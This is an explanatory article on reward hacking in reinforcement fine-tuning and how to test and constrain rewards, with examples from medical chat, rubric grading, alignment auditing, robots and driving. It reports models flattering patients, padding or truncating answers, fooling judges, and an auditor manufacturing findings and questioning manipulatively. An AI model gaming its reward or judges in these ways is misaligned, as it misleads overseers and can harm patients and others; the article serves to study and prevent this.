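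Wong and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. Their comparison run left out the patients' suggestions, and well-designed monitors later reduced flattery to about the level in that run. The models trained with the loophole also picked up habits the reward didn't directly score. They wrote "You're absolutely right" more often, overstated how serious symptoms were, and recommended emergency care too readily.

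Even the 1.0 reward doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is correct. The reference answers came from a website where physicians reply to patients, and another language model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether each answer was consistent with the reference. People who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 96 percent of them, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87 to 99 percent. The check also doesn't show whether the physicians were right.

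### Changing weights and adding penalties

Many projects combine several scores into one reward, and the weights determine which scores training raises at the expense of others. Wong and colleagues also trained a model to write short biographies, with scores for detail, writing quality and correctness, measured as the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. With equal weights, training raised correctness from 23 to 49 percent. Doubling the weight on detail raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, but correctness fell to 11 percent as the model filled its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

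Equal weights were not really safe either. Under the equal-weight formula, the model that invented facts scores 1.46. The model trained on that formula scores at most about 1.40, which is the sum of its three scores before a deduction for overly simple prose. So a dishonest strategy would have scored higher under the original reward too, but training hadn't found it. A good training run is therefore weak evidence that its reward is sound.

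Another approach is to penalise known tricks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, where a model could skip its reasoning and state the answer, or put its reasoning outside the required section. Their reward was

total = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × skipped-reasoning penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

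To detect skipped reasoning, a program measured how closely the reasoning section resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is". The layout penalty applied when too many words came before the reasoning section. Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 similar questions and 200 broader health questions. The table compares these models with models fine-tuned without the penalties.

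| Model and test | Accuracy without → with penalties | Cheating rate without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, exam questions | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, broader questions | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, exam questions | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, broader questions | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen, but Llama got worse on the broader questions by both measures. The cheating rates are also hard to interpret, because the same detectors determined the penalties in training and measured cheating in the tests. A model that learned to skip its reasoning and avoid the phrases on the list would appear to have improved. The reward also created an incentive to do this, because a correct answer without reasoning still earned at least 0.5 if the layout was right, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer earned nothing.

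Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare answers, and report that these people preferred the penalised Llama model's answers to the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the untrained model had no fine-tuning. The figures also conflict, since a preference that strong in 150 comparisons would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27, but the reported value is 13.36.

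### Checking claims against medical evidence

A more ambitious grader checks what a medical answer actually claims. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature before it answered. A checker split each answer into separate claims and labelled each one as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it, or neutral. The reward was

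reward = correctness score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

The checker score is the average of the scores for all claims. Each claim gets +1 if it is supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, multiplied by the checker's confidence. Ji and colleagues compared four checkers on 1,479 questions and measured how similar the trained models' answers were to physicians' reference answers.

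| Checker used in training | Claims labelled as supported | Similarity to reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.538 |
| Medical language model, judging by word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small classifier trained on clinical text | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini finds the claims, the medical model judges them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini does both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

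The medical language model labelled more than 97 percent of claims as neutral, so its checker score was nearly always zero and provided no useful training signal. This happened partly because the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, often only a sentence or two, before passing it to the checker. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labelled as supported from zero to 36 percent.

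GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, and the model being trained found three ways to exploit it. It first shortened its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average, because the formula can give a shorter answer a higher score. If the checker is fully confident, an answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim scores (9 − 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.75, while an answer with a single supported claim scores 1.0. In a medical answer, the omitted claims might include the warning signs that should send a patient to hospital.

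A penalty for short answers brought the average back up to 216 characters, but the model then stopped searching the literature in 98 percent of cases. A bonus of 0.1 for searching fixed that, but the answers shrank again to 141 characters. Later the model started answering in Chinese, which the checker's English instructions didn't handle well, until the developers told the model to answer in English.

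Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one. Their evidence is thin, because they ran each setup once and the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be chance. The model trained with a checker that labelled everything neutral scored 0.599, almost as well as the best one. They attribute its gain over the starting model to the checking step, which forced answers into a usable format. Similarity to a physician's wording is also a poor measure of safety, since changing "do" to "do not" can reverse the advice while barely altering the text.

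In this study, answer length and search behaviour were more useful warnings of cheating than the share of claims labelled as supported. A high share does not by itself indicate cheating. When the team used the small classifier to train another model, Qwen3-4B, the classifier labelled 85 percent of claims as supported, but the same collapse did not occur.

### Written rubrics

OpenAI developed an early version of rubric grading to replace some of the human feedback in its safety training. Mu and colleagues broke the company's policy on unsafe requests into short yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model. On a measure combining safety and usefulness, the model trained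 this way scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

Even on such simple statements, the smallest judge got 44 percent right and the largest 94 percent.

Those rules mostly concerned how to refuse or comply, and a judge can check for an apology without knowing medicine. Researchers later began writing a separate rubric for every prompt, and by 2025 they were using rubric scores to train models on medical and scientific questions. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. For such questions, the judge has to assess facts and advice, and the rubric's writers have to anticipate how an answer could go wrong.

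Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined these two problems separately. In the general form of the reward, an answer gains points for each desirable thing it contains and each undesirable thing it avoids, and the total is divided by the maximum. A rubric for the chest-pain question might look like this:

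| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names a possible heart attack | +5 |
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | +5 |
| Explains the warning signs | +2 |
| States that it is safe to wait | −8 |

The maximum is 20 points. A brief answer that names the heart attack and tells the patient to call an ambulance scores (5 + 5 + 8) ÷ 20 = 0.90. An empty answer scores 0.40, only because it doesn't say that waiting is safe.

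An answer might name the heart attack and explain the warning signs, but say it is safe to wait and to call an ambulance only if the pain gets worse. A strict judge gives this answer 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. A lenient judge also gives credit for the remark about the ambulance, raising the score to 0.60. The lenient judge's mistake puts an answer that could kill the patient above an empty one. The rubric is part of the problem because it lets good points offset a fatal error. Giving the whole answer zero if it fails a critical criterion would prevent this, as would a safety limit separate from the reward.

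Mahmoud and colleagues studied the judge's mistakes by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria and the strong judge about 5 percent, measured against the majority grade from these three models.

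These figures greatly understated the problem during training. The team measured the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 percent at the start to 65 percent at the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising.

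Weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36 percent of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. Splitting a criterion such as "names a heart attack and tells the patient to call an ambulance" into two should reduce the first kind of mistake, and it takes almost no extra work.

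Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the reference models used the rubric, they chose the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the starting model's on 86 percent of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the starting model's answers on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

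The likely explanation is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once. No clinicians compared the overall quality of the answers, so the reference models may have rated them lower just for their length. A fall in factual correctness is still serious for a medical model.

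### Comparing answers in pairs

A grader can also compare two answers to the same task, which avoids having to define what a score of seven out of ten means. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried this in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* after two other rewards had failed. They were training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour, some of which they had planted.

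Both failed rewards were pointwise, meaning the judge scored one investigation at a time. The first rewarded alarming findings, and the second gave a yes-or-no reward in tests with planted behaviour. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions its investigation hadn't established. It also became aggressive and manipulative in its questioning.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also filled half of each training batch with targets that had nothing planted in them, to test for false alarms. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored over 99 for avoiding false alarms. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward didn't score realism separately.

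The pairwise reward clearly held up better here, but Rosu and Wang found that they also needed the harmless targets to keep false alarms low. A medical assistant rewarded for spotting emergencies would likewise probably need plenty of training cases in which the patient has nothing seriously wrong.

Pairwise comparison picks a winner even when both answers are dangerous, so the reward can rise without any answer becoming acceptable. The model can also learn to exploit the judge's preferences. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to fool even the stronger judge set aside for evaluation, and reached a win rate of almost 90 percent on a creative-writing benchmark. Comparing every pair among 16 rollouts takes 120 judgements per question, while pointwise scoring takes 16. Comparing each rollout with one fixed reference answer also takes 16.

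### How OpenAI's models came to talk about goblins

Companies with far more resources than most fine-tuning teams also reward the wrong thing by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often.

The cause was a grader meant to encourage a playful style, which OpenAI had used to train "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered users. In 76 percent of the datasets staff examined, the grader tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

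OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The company thinks that reusing model-written answers as training data reinforced the habit. It withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in its coding tool.

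The goblins were harmless, but the same fault in a grader for a medical assistant could have worse results. If the grader slightly preferred reassuring answers, the model might start to reassure people who should be in hospital. That would also be harder to notice than a goblin. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins by comparing the scores of answers with and without them, and a team can make the same kind of comparison before training starts.

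### Testing the reward before training

The test has four parts. The first three are meant to find faults in the reward while it is still easy to repair, and the fourth prepares a check for the training run.

**1. Score deliberately bad answers.** For a sample of tasks, specialists write one good answer and several bad ones, each with a different fault:

| Bad answer | Fault in the grader that it can reveal |
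|---|---|
| Empty, or a single colon | Credit for doing nothing |
| Agrees with a mistaken patient | Reward for flattery |
| Lists every possible diagnosis | Credit for mentioning things |
| Good advice with one fatal dose | Good points that outweigh a dangerous one |
| Right diagnosis, but no mention of an ambulance | A missing or underweighted criterion |
| Invented citations and praise for its own accuracy | Trust in how an answer presents itself |
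| One short, safe claim | A score that penalises completeness |

No bad answer should outscore the good one for the same task. The team should also compare the bad answers' scores with each other, because GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring of them when the model can't produce a good one. For example, if an answer that recommends a fatal dose outscores an honest "I don't know", the reward needs to change.

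The test should also include good answers with unusual wording, since checks for exact wording often reject them. To find out whether the reward favors irrelevant content, the team can add something like a joke or a reassuring phrase to good answers and see whether their scores consistently go up.

**2. Searching for undeserved high scores.** The simplest method is to calculate the reward for fixed strategies, such as always agreeing or always sending the patient to hospital. In the medical chat environment, this takes a few minutes and shows that always agreeing earns 0.75, while the starting model's own diagnoses earn about 0.25. The team can also sample thousands of answers from the starting model and have a specialist read those with the highest scores.

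After that, another model should try to raise its score by any means, with several attempts at each task. In the coding tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker gamed 28.5 percent of tasks when it could try repeatedly, compared with 18.4 percent in a single attempt. As with the tasks, the search for exploits needs repeating after each repair. After one group trained its judges to resist the tricks it had found, a new search found others that worked 9 to 31 percent of the time.

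A short trial run is useful but can give false confidence. In an experiment with eight biases planted in the judge, models started exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a 50-step trial would have shown no exploitation.

**3. Comparing independent graders.** Several graders should score the same answers, and the team should read the cases where they disagree. The most important cases are those where the grader used in training gives credit and the others don't, because a model can learn to produce more of these answers. The graders should come from different companies, but even then they are less independent than they appear. In one study, the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the nine together provided about two independent votes.

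Clinicians therefore also need to grade some of the answers. Their sample should include many dangerous answers, because a judge can agree with clinicians on 96 percent of a typical sample and still miss most of the fatal errors in it.

**4. The team should keep one grader out of training.** If the model learns to fool the grader that supplies its reward, that grader's scores won't reveal it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same answers to questions outside the training set. The gap between their scores shows how much the training grader overrates the model. The team should decide beforehand how large a gap will stop the run.

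The reserved grader should also assess answers without the rubric, because a stronger judge using the same rubric will miss the same omissions. Where repeated grading costs too much, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much those answers' probability under the model drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks while the model is still learning what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the reference models' scores peaked.

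A reserved grader loses its value if the team keeps adjusting the reward until that grader gives it high scores. The final design would then suit the grader's particular weaknesses, even though training never used its scores. If the grader's results have led to a redesign, the next run needs a new reserved grader.

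## Limiting how far training can move the model

A reward can pass every test and still have an undetected fault. Developers can reduce the damage from such a fault by limiting how far training moves the model. A KL penalty does this by keeping the model's answers close to those of the starting model. Developers can also cap a separately measured harm, such as collisions per trip, so that a higher task reward can't make up for exceeding the cap.

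### How the KL penalty works

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a trained model π and its starting model π_ref, it is a sum over all possible answers y:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as training makes some answers much more likely than they were. Training then maximises

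average reward − β × KL

where β is the penalty weight that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model near its starting point.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out which model scores highest on this objective. They treat the model as first choosing a habit (a recurring way of answering) and then writing the answer. If the starting model uses habit r with probability p_ref(r), and answers of that kind succeed at a rate g(r), the optimal probability is

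p*(r) = p_ref(r) × exp(g(r) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each habit's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the habit's success rate, and a smaller β makes that factor grow faster.

Suppose a medical assistant has a safe habit of asking about warning signs first and an unsafe habit of giving a confident diagnosis straight away. Suppose also that the grader gives confident diagnoses higher scores.

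| | Safe habit | Unsafe habit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability × factor, β = 1 | 0.9 × e^0.5 = 1.48 | 0.1 × e^0.9 = 0.25 |
| **Optimal probability, β = 1** | **0.86** | **0.14** |
| Probability × factor, β = 0.1 | 0.9 × e^5 = 133.6 | 0.1 × e^9 = 810.3 |
| **Optimal probability, β = 0.1** | **0.14** | **0.86** |

With a KL penalty weight of 1, the probability of the safe habit barely declines. With a weight of 0.1, the two habits almost exactly swap probabilities. The average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.84, while the penalty is only 0.16 (0.1 times the KL divergence of 1.58). The two habits are equally likely at a weight of about 0.18.

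If both habits had the same success rate, their factors would be equal and would cancel out, so nothing would change at any penalty weight. These figures are for training that reaches the optimum, and a real run may stop well before that.

### The drift bound

Cho and colleagues use the same formula to limit how much safety can change. Let s(r) be the share of answers from habit r that are safe, and let w(r) = exp(g(r) ÷ β) be the factor from the table. Then

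change in the safety rate ≤ |Cov(s, w)| ÷ average of w

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is negative when unsafe habits tend to earn more, positive when safe ones do, and zero when safety and success are independent. In the example with β = 1, it is −0.073 and the average factor is 1.73, which gives a change of 0.042. That is exactly the fall from 0.9 to 0.858, because the two sides of the formula are in fact equal at the optimum.

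If safety and success are independent, the optimal model is just as safe as the starting model. This is the main theoretical result, and it depends heavily on that assumption.

For cases where the assumption fails, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the change in the rate. It is the square root of the chi-square divergence between the two models, another measure of how far the probabilities have moved. For the example with β = 1, the bound is 0.14, about three times the real change. The bound is uninformative when the drift is large. With β = 0.1 it is 2.5, but a rate between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

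The covariance formula is more useful in practice, because a team can estimate the covariance before training. It can sample answers from the starting model, score them with the grader, and have specialists label the unsafe ones. If the unsafe answers score higher on average than the safe ones, the team should expect drift and fix the reward, since the penalty would only slow the drift.

### What the experiments found

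Cho and colleagues compared six reinforcement fine-tuned models with the models they started from. All six came from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. Five were trained on mathematics and one on code, with rewards that a program could verify. The team trained three of the six and downloaded the rest. It also tested two 32-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning.

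Each model then received 1,418 harmful or sensitive requests from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Requests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails | 1,000 | A broad range of harmful requests |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Hate speech |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Physical danger |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Harmful questions |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Polarising topics such as immigration |

One automated judge gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or not. On average, reinforcement fine-tuning left the harm score almost unchanged (−0.02) and reduced the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.83 and the share by 25 percentage points.

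The average gives too favourable a picture, however. These are the shares of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails, by far the largest benchmark:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
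| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The improvement comes entirely from two models that initially answered most harmful requests. The other four got worse on this measure. Most of those changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the last one probably isn't. In that row, the model that was safest at the start became more than 1.5 times as likely to give a harmful answer, and its harm score on the same benchmark rose from 1.09 to 1.35. This row is the most relevant to a safety-critical project, which would normally start from a model with good safety training.

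The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also imperfect because the 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO changed much less, which gave training less opportunity to make it unsafe. It reached only 17 percent on a hard mathematics competition, while the two supervised models improved from 13 percent to 53 and 60 percent.

The KL penalty is also unlikely to be what kept these models safe. In their own runs, Cho and colleagues set its weight at 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.001, if a habit raised the success rate by one percentage point, training to the optimum would multiply its odds by e^10, or about 22,000. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards. This at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The more likely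 explanations are that training stopped early, and that a reward for correct mathematics gave the models little reason to change how they respond to harmful requests.

### Where the argument breaks down

Mathematics suits the independence assumption because whether a model can solve an equation has little to do with whether it will write hate speech. In medicine, the same answer has to be both successful and safe, and a faulty grader can score unsafe answers higher than safe ones. In Wong and colleagues' medical chat environment, always agreeing with the patient earned an average reward of 0.75, against about 0.25 for the starting model's own diagnoses. If we treat these as two behaviours, training to the optimum with a weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing by e^5, or nearly 150.

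The five benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, so they don't test for this kind of drift. A model that has learned to flatter patients or tamper with its tests could still refuse every harmful request. Reward hacking arose in Wong and colleagues' runs even though they used KL regularisation.

The penalty also does not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. Suppose training raises the probability of a fatal dosing error from 0.1 to 1 percent. The KL divergence is only 0.014. Training the model to begin every answer with a greeting it previously used 1 percent of the time produces a divergence of 4.6, more than 300 times as much. A penalty strong enough to prevent the dosing error would prevent almost all learning.

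A KL penalty is still worth using because it slows drift that nobody anticipated, and the team doesn't have to define the danger in advance. The divergence is also useful to watch during training, since a sudden jump is a good reason to read some outputs. To choose the penalty's weight, a team could run short trials at several values and compare the resulting models on safety tests and the task. A weight from another project is a poor guide because the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward.

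Developers can also restrict training to certain parts of the model. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze a driving model's 48.3 million parameters before reinforcement fine-tuning. They trained only 0.54 million parameters added to the part that chooses the car's path, along with a separate network that estimates future reward. They also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. Freezing the original parameters leaves the car's perception unchanged, but a small change to the part that chooses the path can still be dangerous.

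### A separate limit on safety costs

Most rewards combine the task and safety in a weighted sum, such as task reward minus 0.8 for each collision. Enough task reward can then buy off any number of collisions. A constrained objective keeps the two apart:

maximise average task reward, subject to average safety cost ≤ d

The developers choose the limit d. The usual way to train a model on such an objective is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a penalty weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. The model learns to maximise task reward − λ × cost. The program then measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

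new λ = old λ + α × (measured cost − d)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ can't fall below zero. The penalty grows while the model is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

Take a delivery robot that can choose between two routes, with a limit of one collision per trip and α = 0.2:

| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8 |
| Collisions | 3 | 1 |
| Total at λ = 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
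| Total at λ = 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

At λ = 0.8, the robot takes the fast route and collides three times. The update raises λ to 0.8 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.2, so the slow route now scores higher. Once the robot takes the slow route, the number of collisions equals the limit and λ stops changing.

Suppose the robot later discovers a shortcut that earns 20 points with five collisions. If the developers had fixed the weight at 1.2 from the start, the shortcut would score 14 and the robot would keep using it. An adjustable multiplier rises by 0.8 with each update, and after three updates the slow route is the better choice again.

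The limit applies only to the average. A robot that makes 99 trips without a collision and then collides 100 times on the next is still within a limit of one collision per trip. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bound on total cost doesn't guarantee safety at every moment. Setting the limit at zero doesn't solve this, because the multiplier can then never fall, and the model may learn that doing nothing is safest.

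The multiplier can also overshoot. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, a 2026 study of connected and autonomous vehicles, found that a fast-growing multiplier made tracking error and safety oscillate under two standard constrained methods. The study trained each model with only one seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Combining a safety limit with GRPO

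GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates combining task rewards with safety costs. Suppose a driving model's task rewards have a standard deviation of 10 within a group of 16 rollouts, and the car crashes in one of them. If a crash counts as a cost of 1, the standard deviation of the cost is only 0.24. A team that weights reward and cost equally, subtracts the cost from the reward and then normalises the result gives safety about one-fortieth of the task's influence.

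Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this also interferes with the multipliers. All the terms share one divisor, so raising the multiplier for collisions also changes the influence of every other term. Their method normalises the reward and each cost separately before combining them. It also sets each limit as a rate, such as violations in no more than 1 percent of rollouts, which is easier to choose than a penalty weight.

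Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a driving benchmark, on mathematics problems, and in a simple grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. They report that the method kept closer to the limits in all three, with task performance as good or better. *GPAgentBench-2K*, a 2026 benchmark for clinical AI agents, applies the same method to medical decisions and also removes inadmissible actions before the model chooses. Removing actions is stricter than any penalty, but it only works for actions that someone can list.

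Even with separate normalisation, GRPO can't correct unsafe behaviour that occurs in every rollout. If the car runs a red light in all 16 rollouts, the safety advantage is zero, so the multiplier has no effect however high it rises. The team has to include some tasks or starting conditions in which the model at least sometimes behaves safely.

### Evidence from robots

An older approach was to write safety down as rules. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) used a finite-state machine, a small program that tracks what has happened and which rules now apply. In a game modelled on Minecraft, for example, touching lava could be forbidden until the agent had collected wood and visited a workbench. After a violation, the program moved to a state it couldn't leave and replaced the task reward with a penalty, so later success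 couldn't make up for the violation. The paper reported close to the minimum number of violations in the game, a 3D shooter and a language-model task. Rules like these suit hazards that depend on the order of events, but someone has to write each rule, and the system has to detect hazards such as lava.

Newer work applies limits to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated homes. They defined five kinds of hazard:

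- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation added 1 to the safety cost. The table gives the success rate and the average safety cost per attempt.

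| Model | Find an object | Pick one up | Fetch one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43%, cost 13.5 | 86%, cost 10.3 | 14%, cost 14.0 |
| Trained on task reward only | 82%, cost 12.4 | 91%, cost 7.1 | 61%, cost 43.4 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | 75%, cost 4.8 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 45%, cost 18.2 |
| Trained with a safety limit | 87%, cost 1.9 | 93%, cost 0.4 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

Training on task reward alone made the fetching robot much more successful but tripled its safety violations. Compared with that model, adding the safety limit cut total violations across the three tasks by 84 percent and raised success by about three percentage points on average. When Zhang and colleagues tried four fixed penalties on one task, none that stayed within the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier. This is good evidence for the method, but the robot still averages eight violations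 per fetching attempt, which is too many for use in a kitchen with people.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots impossible tasks. The model trained on task reward alone had an average safety cost of 71.7, compared with 14.6 for the starting model and 2.2 for the model trained with a safety limit. Reinforcement fine-tuning had apparently taught the unconstrained model to keep trying even when the task could not succeed.

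The limit protected only against hazards that the robot met in training. When the team trained the robot in plain single rooms without the specially arranged hazards, its cost in the full test was 5.0, slightly worse than with a fixed penalty. Changing the colours, lighting or materials in the scene also pushed the robot over the limit for finding objects, which was 2.32. The robot met this limit under normal conditions, but its cost rose to 3.10 when the team changed the colours.

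### Limits for individual moments

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to avoid having to trade task reward against safety. They train a second network, a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. When the critic estimates that it can, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update ignores the task reward and trains the robot to recover.

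This method had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA's in all five simulated environments. The paper reports an average reduction of 57 percent, but its own table gives 47 percent if we average the five reductions, or 55 percent if we compare the totals. The share of attempts that succeeded without any violation rose by an average of 13 percentage points. For one robot, Tayal and Nambi also tried using the same critic as an ordinary penalty instead of switching between two kinds of update. The share of violation-free successes fell from 54 to 33 percent and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so the switching seems to help.

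The critic learns from another AI model, which rates each camera image for things like the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room to manoeuvre. The safety cost is therefore also a grader, with the same weaknesses as other graders. Tayal and Nambi found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters judged rare situations badly. When they replaced the ratings with a simple collision signal, the robot became more cautious in two of the four environments, with a much lower cost but far fewer successes. They haven't yet tried the method on physical robots.

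A limit used in training also cannot stop a dangerous movement after release. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and proposes a separate layer that enforces safety constraints while the robot is running. The two approaches can be used together, since a robot that has learned to keep its distance will need the layer less often, and the layer can stop some of the dangerous movements that training did not prevent.

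### Driving and the gap between simulator and road

Developers run most of this training in simulators. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that rewards from physical trials are expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. Unlike a language model writing bad answers during training, a car trying unsafe manoeuvres on a public road could injure people.

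The simulator has to respond to what the car does. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recorded drive, but its plan doesn't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car moves along its chosen path, so small steering errors can build up into a crash. *Lao Siji* (2026) found that open-loop scores reflect closed-loop driving ability only weakly. Its developers started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. Before closed-loop training, steering failures outnumbered front collisions by at least 2.5 to 1, so they aimed the training at steering.

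There is some evidence that closed-loop training makes driving safer. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model that practised in a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. In closed-loop simulation, the driving model had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than a leading alternative. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms, using a video world model that predicts progress and the risk of collision. Practice in a world model takes few resources, but if the world model is wrong about how a pedestrian moves, the car can learn to rely on the error.

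The reward in Lim and colleagues' driving project is a useful example of what a safety cost can leave out. At each step, the car earned

reward = route completion × lane alignment − corridor penalty − safety penalty

The first two terms range from 0 to 1. The corridor penalty applies when the car strays between 1 and 4 metres from its path. The safety penalty is 1 for colliding, leaving the road or crossing a boundary, any of which also ends the episode. The reward is a weighted sum, so it doesn't guarantee any particular crash rate. A car that crashes early loses all its later reward, but a crash on the last step subtracts only 1 point, which is as much as a single perfect step adds.

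Traffic lights don't appear in this formula or in the labels that the car's planner learned from. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore drive through a red light. The formula doesn't penalize this if no other car is crossing. A constrained objective would have the same gap, because a multiplier can only enforce a constraint that someone has defined. The KL penalty wouldn't help either, since the starting model learned from the same incomplete labels.

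A team can look for such gaps by working through accident reports, traffic law or clinical guidelines and checking that each serious hazard adds to the cost. Setting a separate limit for each type of cost also helps. If collisions and red-light violations share one limit, a model that has fewer minor scrapes can run more red lights without exceeding it. People who didn't write the cost function should check it for gaps, then watch the model in situations where it could earn a high reward by doing something dangerous.

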